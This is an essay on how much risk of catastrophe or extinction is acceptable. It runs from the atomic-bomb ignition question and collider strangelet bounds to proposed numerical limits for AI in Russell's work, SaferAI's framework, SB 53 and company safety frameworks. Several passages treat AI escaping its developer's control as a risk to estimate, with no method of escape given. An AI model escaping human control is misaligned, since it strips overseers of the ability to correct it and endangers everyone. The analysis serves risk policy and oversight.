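In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon headed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who led the laboratory's theoretical division, recounted these events in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe soon calculated that the reaction was incredibly unlikely, but he said Compton never saw his calculations.

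In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported Compton as saying that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. In Buck's article, Compton also said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. The second remark implies that no risk of extinction is acceptable, so Compton does not seem to have had a settled view.

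The world had about 2.3 billion people at the time, so a probability of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths. That is far fewer than the tens of millions killed in the Second World War, which may be why the limit seemed defensible. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) warns against treating the bomb project as a guide to later technologies, partly because the world is no longer on the brink of total war.

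Compton's figure probably didn't come from a calculation. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the physics in 1946, and their report contains no probability. In 2000, Bethe suggested to the physicist Adrian Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", and called it far too large. Kent reports this in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). Bethe also wrote in a published letter that ignition was "simply impossible", not a matter of probabilities. Kent thinks Compton did give the figure, because Compton never corrected Buck. If so, it is evidence of what one senior scientist thought he could defend, but not of the actual risk.

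The written evidence left more room for doubt than Bethe did. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog points out that the 1946 report's conclusion includes a "distant possibility" that the atmosphere could burn in some more complicated way, and a call for more work. Teller wrote in 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be for a hydrogen bomb, because physicists were extrapolating further from known facts at the time of that test. Two scientists at the Livermore laboratory ruled out ignition in 1979, 34 years after the test.

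The figure has recently come up again in discussions of AI. In 2025, Max Tegmark and three of his students at MIT proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Freethought Blogs' *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) quotes a news report of the proposal that gives Compton's odds as one in three million. Horgan's article gives the same odds, but both are mistaken, since Buck's figure was three in one million, nine times higher. The Compton constant is an estimate of risk, so a company that calculated it would still need a limit to compare it with.

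### The bounds for the RHIC collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. *Scientific American* printed a letter about whether the machine could create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it couldn't, but mentioned another speculative danger, the strangelet. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of collider risk, observes that his attempt to reassure people seems to have started a new fear.

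A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains many strange quarks, a kind of particle absent from ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it had consumed the Earth, though a positively charged one would be harmless. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think that strangelets do not exist, and that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) could not make such dangerous ones even if they did.

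Some of them also looked for evidence that didn't depend on the theory. Cosmic rays have been smashing heavy nuclei together for billions of years. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, reasoned as follows:

1. If cosmic rays made slow, dangerous strangelets in space, some would end up inside new stars and destroy them, which would look like a supernova.
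2. Astronomers see fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and they would have noticed if strangelets caused an extra 50%.
3. The chance that one RHIC collision makes a dangerous strangelet must therefore be below 10⁻¹⁹.
4. RHIC would produce about 2×10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the risk is below 2×10⁻⁹ a year, or 2×10⁻⁸ over its planned ten years.

In the most pessimistic case considered, a strangelet would take about ten billion years to consume the Earth and a hundred times longer to consume a star. The bound would then be a hundred times weaker, at 2×10⁻⁶ over ten years.

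Dar and colleagues concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. Kent points out that this does not follow. At a rate of 2×10⁻⁹ dangerous strangelets a year, RHIC would make an average of one in that time, so the chance of at least one would be 63%.

A second group, which wrote a report at Brookhaven's request, based its bounds on the survival of the Moon. Cosmic rays have hit the Moon's surface for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. In the first version, the group wrote that a bound as weak as one in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". The group revised the report after Kent criticised this.

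The revised version, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, gives bounds on the probability of catastrophe that range from 2×10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ over ten years, depending on how pessimistic the assumptions are. It omits the first version's reassuring remarks and does not say what limit would be acceptable. Jaffe and colleagues base their case on theory instead. In one model of how nuclei form, the chance that RHIC would ever make a particular type of negative strangelet is about 2×10⁻³⁵. Kent believes the US government approved the experiment partly because of the first version, and he found no sign that Brookhaven sought approval again.

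### From a bound to 120 deaths

Kent's main objection is that the physicists looked at the probability without multiplying it by the number of people who would die. The world had about six billion people, so a probability of 2×10⁻⁸ comes to 120 expected deaths. The weakest lunar bound, 10⁻⁵, comes to 60,000. To keep expected deaths below one, the probability had to be below about 1.6×10⁻¹⁰.

He then asks whether the government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public, say through a radiation leak. He thinks it clearly would not, and guesses that most people would accept no more than about ten deaths. Álvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists who derived the bound, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. The best argument for De Rújula's view concerns only individual risk, which would be 2×10⁻⁸ per person, about the same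 as an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack.

Kent argues that a small chance of six billion deaths is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. He assumes that communities are averse to risk, meaning that a gamble is at least as bad as the average of its outcomes and that losing N people is at least N times as bad as losing one. Most of the experiments on accidents contradict the second assumption. But Kent's conclusion holds even if people aren't averse to large accidents, because if every death counts equally, the gamble is exactly as bad as 120 certain deaths.

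If each additional death counts for less, the result is weaker. With the exponent of 0.84 from the Swiss road safety experiment, a 2×10⁻⁸ chance of six billion deaths is about as bad as one accident that is certain to kill four people, which is within the range that Kent thinks people might accept for RHIC. So someone who accepts that exponent could approve the experiment on the bound alone.

Kent says that 120 is an upper bound on the expected deaths from RHIC, not an estimate of them. The evidence from stars shows only that the risk is no larger than 2×10⁻⁸, and if current theory is right, the risk is exactly zero. He tests a bound by asking whether we would be happy to proceed if the true probability equalled it. If we would not, the bound is not enough on its own, although it may still help when combined with other arguments. The test is fair because Dar and colleagues had presented their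 bound as sufficient without any theory of strangelets.

The bounds were also less reliable than they looked. Kent explained in a 2015 note that the lunar figures assume an average of one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's lifetime. The Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving at that rate, so its survival is weak evidence against a risk at the stated level. Bounds with 95% confidence would be about three times weaker. Jaffe and colleagues noted a bigger problem with the evidence from stars. If strangelets decayed after slightly more than a ten-millionth of a second, those made in space would be gone before reaching a star, but those made at RHIC could still reach solid matter. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found several other ways the bounds could fail.

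AI developers can't use this kind of evidence because advanced AI systems have never occurred naturally, unlike events similar to the RHIC experiment, which have occurred many times.

### From a radiation rule to 10⁻¹⁵

Kent next looks for a limit consistent with existing policy. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board had published rules for nuclear waste sites. The risk of serious harm to health had to be below 10⁻⁵ a year, and operators had to keep looking for improvements until it was below 10⁻⁶. The board set a separate limit of 10⁻⁶ a year for unlikely natural events, such as earthquakes, that could cause serious harm.

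Kent reads the last rule as a ban on any risk above 10⁻⁶ a year of killing about five people. That allows 5×10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. Dividing by six billion gives 8×10⁻¹⁶, which he rounds to 10⁻¹⁵ a year as the limit for killing everyone. This is equivalent to drawing a line with a slope of 1 on an F-N graph, anchored at five deaths.

The weak point is the assumption of five deaths, which is Kent's own. The board's figures limit the risk to individuals in a "critical group", the people whose habits or location expose them most. Such a group usually has between a few and a few hundred members. Other readings of the same rule give very different limits.

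| Reading of the radiation rule | Expected deaths allowed per year | Limit for killing six billion people, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ for an event that kills 5 people (Kent) | 5×10⁻⁶ | 8×10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10⁻⁶ for an event that kills a group of 300 | 3×10⁻⁴ | 5×10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10⁻⁶ for each person, however many are exposed | 6,000 | 10⁻⁶ |

The last reading is closest to what the board wrote, but the board was thinking of a few people near a waste site and had no reason to ask what its rule would permit if the whole world were the critical group. Kent assumes that the board would have tightened the limit as the group grew. That seems likely, but the rule gives no way to work out by how much.

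Kent's limit also depends on which industry he chose for comparison. The conventional British line for chemical plants allows 0.01 expected deaths a year from one type of accident, 2,000 times as many as Kent's reading of the radiation rule. If he had started from that line, his limit would have been about 1.7×10⁻¹² a year. Nuclear waste is a special case because the people who live near it centuries from now will get no benefit from the electricity. An AI system that helped the people it endangered would be more like a chemical plant.

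### Counting future lives

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Kent supposes that humanity could last as long as the Earth remains habitable, which he takes to be about a billion years, with a population of ten billion and lifespans of a hundred years. This gives 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times the present population, so the limit falls from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² a year.

This factor of ten million depends mostly on how long humanity would otherwise survive. If that were a million years, there would be 10¹⁴ future lives and the limit would be about 10⁻¹⁹. Economists often discount future benefits, and a discount rate of 1% a year would reduce the 10¹⁷ future lives to the equivalent of ten billion. Including them would roughly double the number of lives at stake compared with counting only people alive today, so the limit would be about 5×10⁻¹⁶. But Kent leaves out the possibility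 that people settle other planets, which could make the number of future lives far larger.

Kent rejects discounting because he sees no good reason to prefer a stranger alive today to a stranger in the future. He adds that the radiation board promised people in the future at least as much protection as people today. But the board was concerned with poisoning people who will exist, and did not say that preventing people from existing is a harm. Someone could support strict rules for nuclear waste and still think that a person who is never born has lost nothing.

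Kent concedes that it is hard to say who would suffer this loss. He suggests asking whether it is much worse if everyone dies than if almost everyone dies and the Earth remains habitable. The number of deaths is nearly the same, so anyone who answers yes must care a lot about something besides the number of deaths. That answer doesn't support any particular number, though, and a person might give it because they care about the survival of human culture, not because they want 10¹⁷ people to be born.

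### Benefits, progress and other values

Kent argues that comparing the risk to 120 certain deaths already accounts for the benefits of taking it, since the government would have refused to sacrifice 120 people even for everything RHIC could teach us. At about $8 million per life, the value the US Environmental Protection Agency was using in the 2010s, 120 deaths come to $960 million. If the risk had been at the bound, RHIC's discoveries would have had to be worth about a billion dollars more than the machine cost to build and run.

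The objection is more damaging to the limits of 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻²². Kent accepts that basic research might lead to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and that even a small chance of this could outweigh a risk of 10⁻¹⁵. He replies that Brookhaven never argued that the benefits justified the risk, only that the risk was negligible, which is a different claim.

Critics also say that such strict limits would halt progress. Kent doubts this, because scientists had hardly tried to meet them. He thinks Brookhaven could have tightened its bounds considerably with more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments. Physicists had already met a limit as strict as 10⁻²² in at least one case, when they studied whether a collider could knock the vacuum of space into a lower energy state, a change that would destroy everything it reached. Cosmic rays have caused about 10⁴⁷ comparable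 collisions in the part of the universe that could have affected us, and RHIC would cause 2×10¹¹. This bounds the probability of such a change at about 2×10⁻³⁶ over RHIC's lifetime.

Even that result has a flaw, because nobody could be alive to observe a region of the universe where the vacuum had already collapsed. We would observe our own survival whether such disasters were rare or common. In 2005, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to correct for this by arguing that if such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, whereas the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that natural events of this kind occur less than once in a billion years, a far weaker bound.

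Kent's reply is persuasive for particle physics, where a delay of a few years does little harm and theory can rule out most of the dangers. It is less convincing for technologies that could save lives. About 60 million people die each year, and if AI could prevent even 1% of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 600,000 more deaths.

Another objection is that survival isn't the only thing people value. Individuals take risks for pleasure, so perhaps humanity should too. Kent admits that this is arguable, but says that any other basis for policy would need broad agreement, which does not exist. Unlike a mountaineer, who chooses to risk their own life, anyone who runs an experiment that could destroy the Earth is risking everyone else's.

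### Comparing with natural risks

Some policymakers at Brookhaven and CERN, the European physics laboratory, considered what Kent calls the "asteroid test". Its supporters argue that an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk. A 10-kilometre asteroid hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, a probability of 10⁻⁸ a year. Because humanity might survive, Kent puts the risk of extinction at between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ a year. The test would therefore allow an artificial risk of about 10⁻⁹ a year, a million times his own limit.

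Kent replies that an existing risk doesn't justify adding another. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could not defend itself by saying that far more people die of natural causes. He also notes that the asteroid risk may be avoidable, since scientists are working on ways to deflect asteroids.

Even if his first reply is correct, the comparison can still help a government decide which risk to reduce first. If natural risks were much larger than the artificial one, a government with a limited budget could save more lives by working on asteroids. But the comparison doesn't establish whether the smaller risk is acceptable.

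Asteroids are only one of several natural hazards. The table shows the main ones. The asteroid frequency comes from Kent, and the others come from *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research.

| Natural event | Estimated frequency | Could it kill everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Impact of a 10-km asteroid | Once in 100 million years | Possibly, though some scholars think some people would survive |
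| Flood basalt eruption, lasting hundreds of thousands of years | Once in 20 to 30 million years | Conceivably |
| Eruption as large as Toba, 74,000 years ago | Once in 60,000 to 6 million years | Volcanologists are sceptical |
| Nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst | Once in 250 to 500 million years | Possibly, by depleting the ozone layer |

In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated an upper limit on the yearly probability of human extinction from all natural causes together, including unknown ones, using the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly probability had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a million, so the true probability is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about 10%, so the true probability is probably lower than that too.

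The genus *Homo* has existed for about two million years, which gives a tighter bound. With a yearly extinction probability of 1 in 870,000, the genus would have had about a 10% chance of surviving to the present. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that modern civilisation has weaknesses our ancestors didn't have. A volcanic eruption that hunter-gatherers survived could do more damage to people who depend on global trade for food.

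The figure of 1 in 870,000 a year is an upper bound on the natural risk, not an estimate of it, and the real risk could be a thousand times smaller. Using it to justify a lenient limit for AI, on the grounds that any lower risk is less than the natural one, would repeat the RHIC physicists' mistake. It would also allow up to about 9,400 expected deaths a year. To show that an artificial risk is smaller than the natural one, we would need a lower bound on the natural risk, which can't be found from a record of survival.

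### Weighing extinction against growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. In his simplest example, AI makes people's consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use AI, then stops and keeps the gains.

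In Jones's model, another year of AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Jones assumes that a year of life is initially worth about six times what a person consumes in a year, so a 1% risk is as bad as losing about 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so society should go ahead. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their well-being, and life becomes more valuable relative to consumption. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

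How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a curvature of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. At 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

| Curvature of utility | Years of using AI | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction accepted |
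|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

With a curvature of 1, society accepts a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With a curvature of 2, it stops using AI after less than five years. The answers are also sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk were 2% instead of 1%, the cost would be 12% of consumption, more than the 10% gain, so society shouldn't use AI at all, whatever the curvature.

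Jones then considers the possibility that AI also helps people live longer. This changes the answer a great deal, because longer lives don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. In a simplified calculation, society makes a one-time choice whether to accept a single risk of extinction in return for permanently raising growth from 2% to 10% a year. People discount the future by 1% a year and have a 1% chance of dying each year, which AI might reduce to 0.5%.

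| Curvature of utility | Highest risk worth accepting for faster growth alone | Highest risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 59% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% |

The calculation includes only the interests of people alive now, not those of people who might be born later. For people alive now, extinction is bad mainly because it would cut their lives short. They will die anyway, so a technology that doubles their life expectancy from 100 to 200 years is worth a large risk of extinction.

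Counting future generations would usually make the limit stricter. If we discount the future by only 0.1% a year and assume that new people replace those who die, the highest acceptable risk in exchange for faster growth falls from 5% to about 0.5% at a curvature of 2. Later generations would get rich even at 2% growth, so they gain little from getting rich sooner and lose everything if humanity dies out. At a curvature of 1, however, the acceptable risk rises to 75%. This result reflects the model more than AI, because the model assumes that consumption can grow by 10% a year for thousands of years and keep adding to well-being.

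Even the lowest figure in these tables, about 2%, is trillions of times higher than Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Part of the reason is that Jones looks for the break-even point, where the benefits only just outweigh the risk. Regulators don't let ordinary industries go that far. Suppose a chemical plant produces $100 million of benefits a year. At $8 million per life, its benefits would exceed its costs even if it killed 12 people a year on average, but the British line allows only about 0.01 expected deaths from one type of accident. Regulators also expect the operator to look for a safer way to get the same benefits.

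A 4% risk of extinction from AI might be better than never having AI, but much worse than waiting ten years for the same benefits at a 0.1% risk. Jones's figures are therefore best read as the highest risk that could ever be worthwhile, not as a limit that a regulator should aim for. They also depend on the assumption that the gains are shared as widely as the risk. Someone whose income doesn't grow faster and who doesn't live longer would be accepting a chance of death without any benefit.

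### One in a million for samples from Mars

NASA and the European Space Agency have had to consider another possible source of worldwide harm, because the rock samples they planned to bring back from Mars have a very small chance of containing living organisms that could spread on Earth. In 2012, the European Science Foundation report *Mars Sample Return Backward Contamination* recommended that the chance of releasing even one unsterilised particle should be below one in a million. This limit covered particles as small as 0.01 micrometres across, smaller than almost any virus.

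This is the same number as the individual limit for chemical plants, but it applies to the release of a particle, which would do no harm unless the particle contained something alive that could survive on Earth, spread and cause disease. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the particle carries a living organism, and a one in a million chance that such an organism would wipe out humanity. (Both numbers are invented.) The probability of extinction would then be 10⁻¹⁵ for the whole mission, about the same as Kent's limit for one year. If a release were certain to kill everyone, the same containment standard would allow 8,200 expected deaths.

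A containment standard is useful because engineers can test seals, parachutes and the strength of a capsule, whereas nobody can test how dangerous Martian life would be. Nuclear regulators limit the frequency of core damage for a similar reason. Rocks from Mars already land on Earth as meteorites, which provides some evidence about the danger. But most of them spend a long time in space, where radiation could kill anything inside, so they do not show that a sealed and protected sample would be safe.

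A regulator could also limit the probability that an AI system escapes its developer's control, which is close to the constant Tegmark wants companies to calculate. A limit of one in a million would be strict if an escaped system were very unlikely to do serious harm, but Tegmark's constant concerns an all-powerful AI. If such a system had a one in ten chance of killing everyone once it escaped, that limit would allow 820 expected deaths.

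## The risk thresholds proposed for AI

To compare a limit on AI risk with the British and Dutch lines, we need to know how many deaths it concerns and how often it allows them. A limit that states both is a point on an F-N graph. A limit that states only a death toll is a vertical line, and one that states only a probability is a horizontal line. Most limits in laws and company policies state only a death toll or have no numbers.

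### Russell's limit for extinction

The clearest exception comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Whitworth (2025) quotes him as arguing that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million a year, an acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

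Russell asked for something slightly different in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition* (2025), for which he helped grade AI companies on safety. He wanted proof that companies could cut the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in 100 million (10⁻⁸), "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". If one in ten such losses of control led to extinction, this would limit the resulting yearly risk of extinction to 10⁻⁹, the stricter end of the range he gave Whitworth.

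| Benchmark | Limit for extinction, per year | Russell's range of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ is |
|---|---|---|
| Individual limit of one in a million | 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 times stricter |
| Hong Kong's cut-off, extended | 10⁻⁹ | the same, or up to 10 times laxer |
| UK line, extended | 1.2×10⁻¹² | 820 to 8,200 times laxer |
| Kent's limit from the radiation rule | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 million to 10 million times laxer |
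| Dutch line, extended | 1.5×10⁻²³ | 67 trillion to 670 trillion times laxer |

With 8.2 billion people alive, Russell's range allows between 8.2 and 82 expected deaths a year. The extended British line allows 0.01, and the individual limit allows 8,200. Someone could reasonably choose a figure between 0.01 and 8,200 if they think that a technology with billions of users should be allowed to cause more expected deaths than one chemical plant, but that it is especially bad for everyone to die together.

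Russell's argument from nuclear limits is harder to defend than his extinction threshold itself. His meltdown figure of one in ten million a year is 1,000 times stricter than the American objective for core damage, which is once in 10,000 years, and 100 times stricter than the legal limit in Finland and France. He may have been thinking of the rarer accidents that also release a lot of radiation. If he had started from the American objective and kept the same ratio between meltdown and extinction, he would have allowed an extinction probability of up to 10⁻⁵ a year, or 82,000 expected deaths a year.

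The ratio is also questionable, because it sets the limit for extinction only 10 to 100 times lower than the limit for a meltdown. If a meltdown kills 1,000 people, extinction would kill 8.2 million times as many, so a line through Russell's two figures would have a slope between 0.14 and 0.29. That is far flatter than the lines regulators use, and even flatter than the 0.84 from the Swiss road safety experiment. With a slope of 1, a limit of one in ten million for a meltdown would imply a limit of 1.2×10⁻¹⁴ for extinction.

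These problems have opposite effects on the limit, but correcting both makes it stricter overall. If reactors may melt down once in 10,000 years and each meltdown kills 1,000 people, the limit is 0.1 expected deaths a year. Applied to extinction, that limit would allow a probability of 1.2×10⁻¹¹ a year, which is about 80 to 800 times stricter than Russell's range. Many meltdowns would kill far fewer than 1,000 people, as at Three Mile Island, and assuming a lower toll would make the limit stricter still.

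Russell also told Whitworth that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. Given his limits, that implies a risk of extinction of about one in 1,000 a year. The company bosses' estimates in the same interview run from 10% to 25%, with no period specified. A 10% chance spread over a century comes to about one in 1,000 a year. Spread over ten years, it comes to about one in 100 a year, which would make AI a million to ten million times too dangerous by Russell's standard.

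### Tolerances for economic damage

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, want every AI developer to adopt a risk tolerance, a level of risk that it commits not to exceed. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how AI companies manage risk. Ideally, a developer would state its tolerance as a probability times a severity over a given period, such as a maximum yearly chance of a certain amount of economic damage. If nobody can quantify the severity, the developer could describe a harmful scenario in words and give it a numerical probability.

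They give an example of each. In the first, the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure must be no more than 10% a year. In the second, which they call fictional, a developer must keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

The example about infrastructure is a horizontal line on an F-N graph because it includes no number of deaths. If one such attack in 1,000 killed 50 or more people, the tolerance would allow deaths on that scale once in 10,000 years, which would meet HSE's criterion for a chemical plant. If one in ten did, the tolerance would allow them once a century, 50 times as often as HSE's criterion does.

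We can place the other example on the graph by converting money into lives. At $8 million per life, $500 million of damage is equivalent to about 62 deaths. The British limit for that many deaths is 1.6×10⁻⁴ a year, so a tolerance of 1% is about 60 times laxer. Campos and colleagues were illustrating a method, not recommending these figures, but a company that copied them would accept far more risk than Britain allows a chemical plant.

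Campos and colleagues compare a tolerance to a budget. A developer that wants its model to write better code might allocate more of the budget to cyberattack risk and less to other risks. This works for one developer, but they also describe the tolerance as the total risk society will accept from AI. If ten developers each had a separate budget of 1% a year for $500 million of damage, the chance that at least one caused that much damage would be nearly 10% a year. Somebody therefore has to divide the total among the developers before any of them can use a share.

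### Death tolls without a frequency

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act count an event as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than a billion dollars of damage. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 set the figure at 100 people, but later amendments lowered it to match California's. SB 53 covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to such an event, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. The law sets no minimum probability for a risk to count as foreseeable and material.

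By coincidence, HSE's official criterion for industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths, but HSE added a maximum frequency of one in 5,000 a year. California could not adopt that frequency as its only limit, because "more than 50 people" includes everyone on Earth. The rule would allow a one in 5,000 chance of human extinction each year, or 1.6 million expected deaths a year.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. A developer that violates its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what counts as a violation. If the framework doesn't set a numerical limit on risk, the developer can't be fined for exceeding one.

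Two companies' frameworks also include death tolls. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. xAI's framework set a threshold for misuse of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. It set no equivalent threshold for loss of control, even though that is the main way people expect AI to cause extinction.

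These definitions also differ in how much economic damage they equate with a death. California treats 50 casualties like $1 billion of damage, or $20 million per casualty. The figure is $10 million per death for xAI and roughly $100 million per casualty for OpenAI. A cyberattack that did $50 billion of damage and hurt nobody would reach 50 times California's threshold for a catastrophe but fall short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

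The table compares these definitions with the proposals that do state a likelihood. It counts serious injuries as deaths and uses 2,000 for OpenAI's "thousands".

| Source of the figure | Severity | Stated limit, per year | UK line at that severity, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Human extinction | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1.2×10⁻¹² |
| Campos and colleagues, economic damage | $500 million, equivalent to about 62 deaths | 10⁻² | 1.6×10⁻⁴ |
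| Campos and colleagues, infrastructure | No figure | 10⁻¹ | Depends on the death toll |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | None | 2×10⁻⁴ |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths | None | 10⁻⁴ |
| OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured | None | 5×10⁻⁶ |

### Thresholds with no numbers

At the 2024 Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU said they intended to identify thresholds for severe AI risk, and 16 companies promised to set out their own. Under their commitments, the companies can define these thresholds by what a model can do, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or how people will use the model, so a company can keep its promise without stating a death toll or a probability.

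*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the summit. None expressed its risk tolerance as a severity combined with a probability. Meta scored highest on setting a risk tolerance overall, at only 22%. Its framework lists the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from fraud. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either part of the phrase. It also declined to say what level of risk from misaligned AI it would accept, because it said its thresholds for that danger were still exploratory.

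None of the twelve companies documented how it had chosen its tolerance, and almost none mentioned consulting outsiders about it. NVIDIA came closest to a calculation. It scores a risk by multiplying its likelihood, its severity and how easy it is to observe, but the assessment found no sign that it connects the scores to specific ways a disaster could happen. These findings concern published documents, so a company might use a stricter numerical limit internally.

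Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin. They must define the tiers by a model's capabilities and may add estimates of risk. The Code doesn't specify an acceptable probability or require developers to name one.

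Several companies have since revised their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026 Edition* (2026) found them more complete than before but said that they "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds". It recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical, risk-based ones, and that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if they approach a dangerous level of risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that its graders share those concerns. Their grades may therefore be harsh, but readers can check the frameworks themselves for numerical thresholds.

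### What should an AI limit cover?

Koessler and colleagues found no good general guidance on defining risk thresholds, so they reviewed the limits used in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries and worked out a method. In this method, a regulator or company first decides what type of risk the limit will cover, then how much of that risk to accept.

The type of risk includes both the kind of harm and its cause. A limit could apply to all deaths from AI or only to those caused by biological attacks. A narrower category should have a stricter limit because it makes up a smaller part of the total risk.

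A limit also needs a period and an area. A limit that counted only deaths in the first year after a model's release would fit the way companies plan, but it would miss an attack by terrorists who needed several years to develop a biological weapon with the model's help. The area should probably be the whole world. American nuclear regulators can restrict one of their goals to people within a mile of a plant and another to those within 50 miles, but an AI model can contribute to a cyberattack anywhere.

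A risk threshold also needs a rule for which deaths to attribute to AI. At a minimum, the harm must be something that would not have happened without the model. This could still include many remote effects, so Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit might cover only direct ones. Such a limit would count the victims of someone who misused a model, but not the harm to workers who lost their jobs because of it.

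If AI makes an existing danger worse, the limit should usually apply to marginal risk, the risk the AI system adds. Koessler and colleagues want developers to state this in absolute terms, because the same percentage increase adds far more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks.

The baseline for measuring a system's marginal risk is often unclear. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a biological attack that kills a million people is 10⁻⁴ a year without AI, and rises to 3×10⁻⁴ after three companies release equally capable models. If any one company withdrew its model, terrorists could use one of the other two, so each company could claim that its own marginal risk is zero. Together, the three companies have added 2×10⁻⁴ a year, which is 20,000 times the extended British limit for a million deaths.

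Koessler and colleagues worry that every company might behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to do so. Some frameworks already allowed companies to weaken their safeguards in response to competitors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a clause in which Anthropic said it might do this if a competitor had developed the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI had a similar clause. A company's contribution may indeed be small in that case, but that is a good reason to limit the risk from the industry as a whole, measured against a world without models that have these capabilities.

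### How much risk to accept

Regulators have mostly set the level of acceptable risk by looking at the risks people accept in everyday life, copying other regulators, or comparing costs with benefits. Koessler and colleagues think that most have copied others and that few have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. They suspect that AI may require such an analysis because its benefits may not be comparable to those of any other industry.

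The hardest part of the analysis is weighing harms against benefits. Shipping regulators did this by calculating aviation's ratio of deaths to revenue and applying it to ships. If the ratio were, for illustration, one death per billion dollars, an AI company with $50 billion of revenue would be allowed 50 expected deaths a year. That is equivalent to an extinction probability of 6×10⁻⁹ a year, which is within Russell's range.

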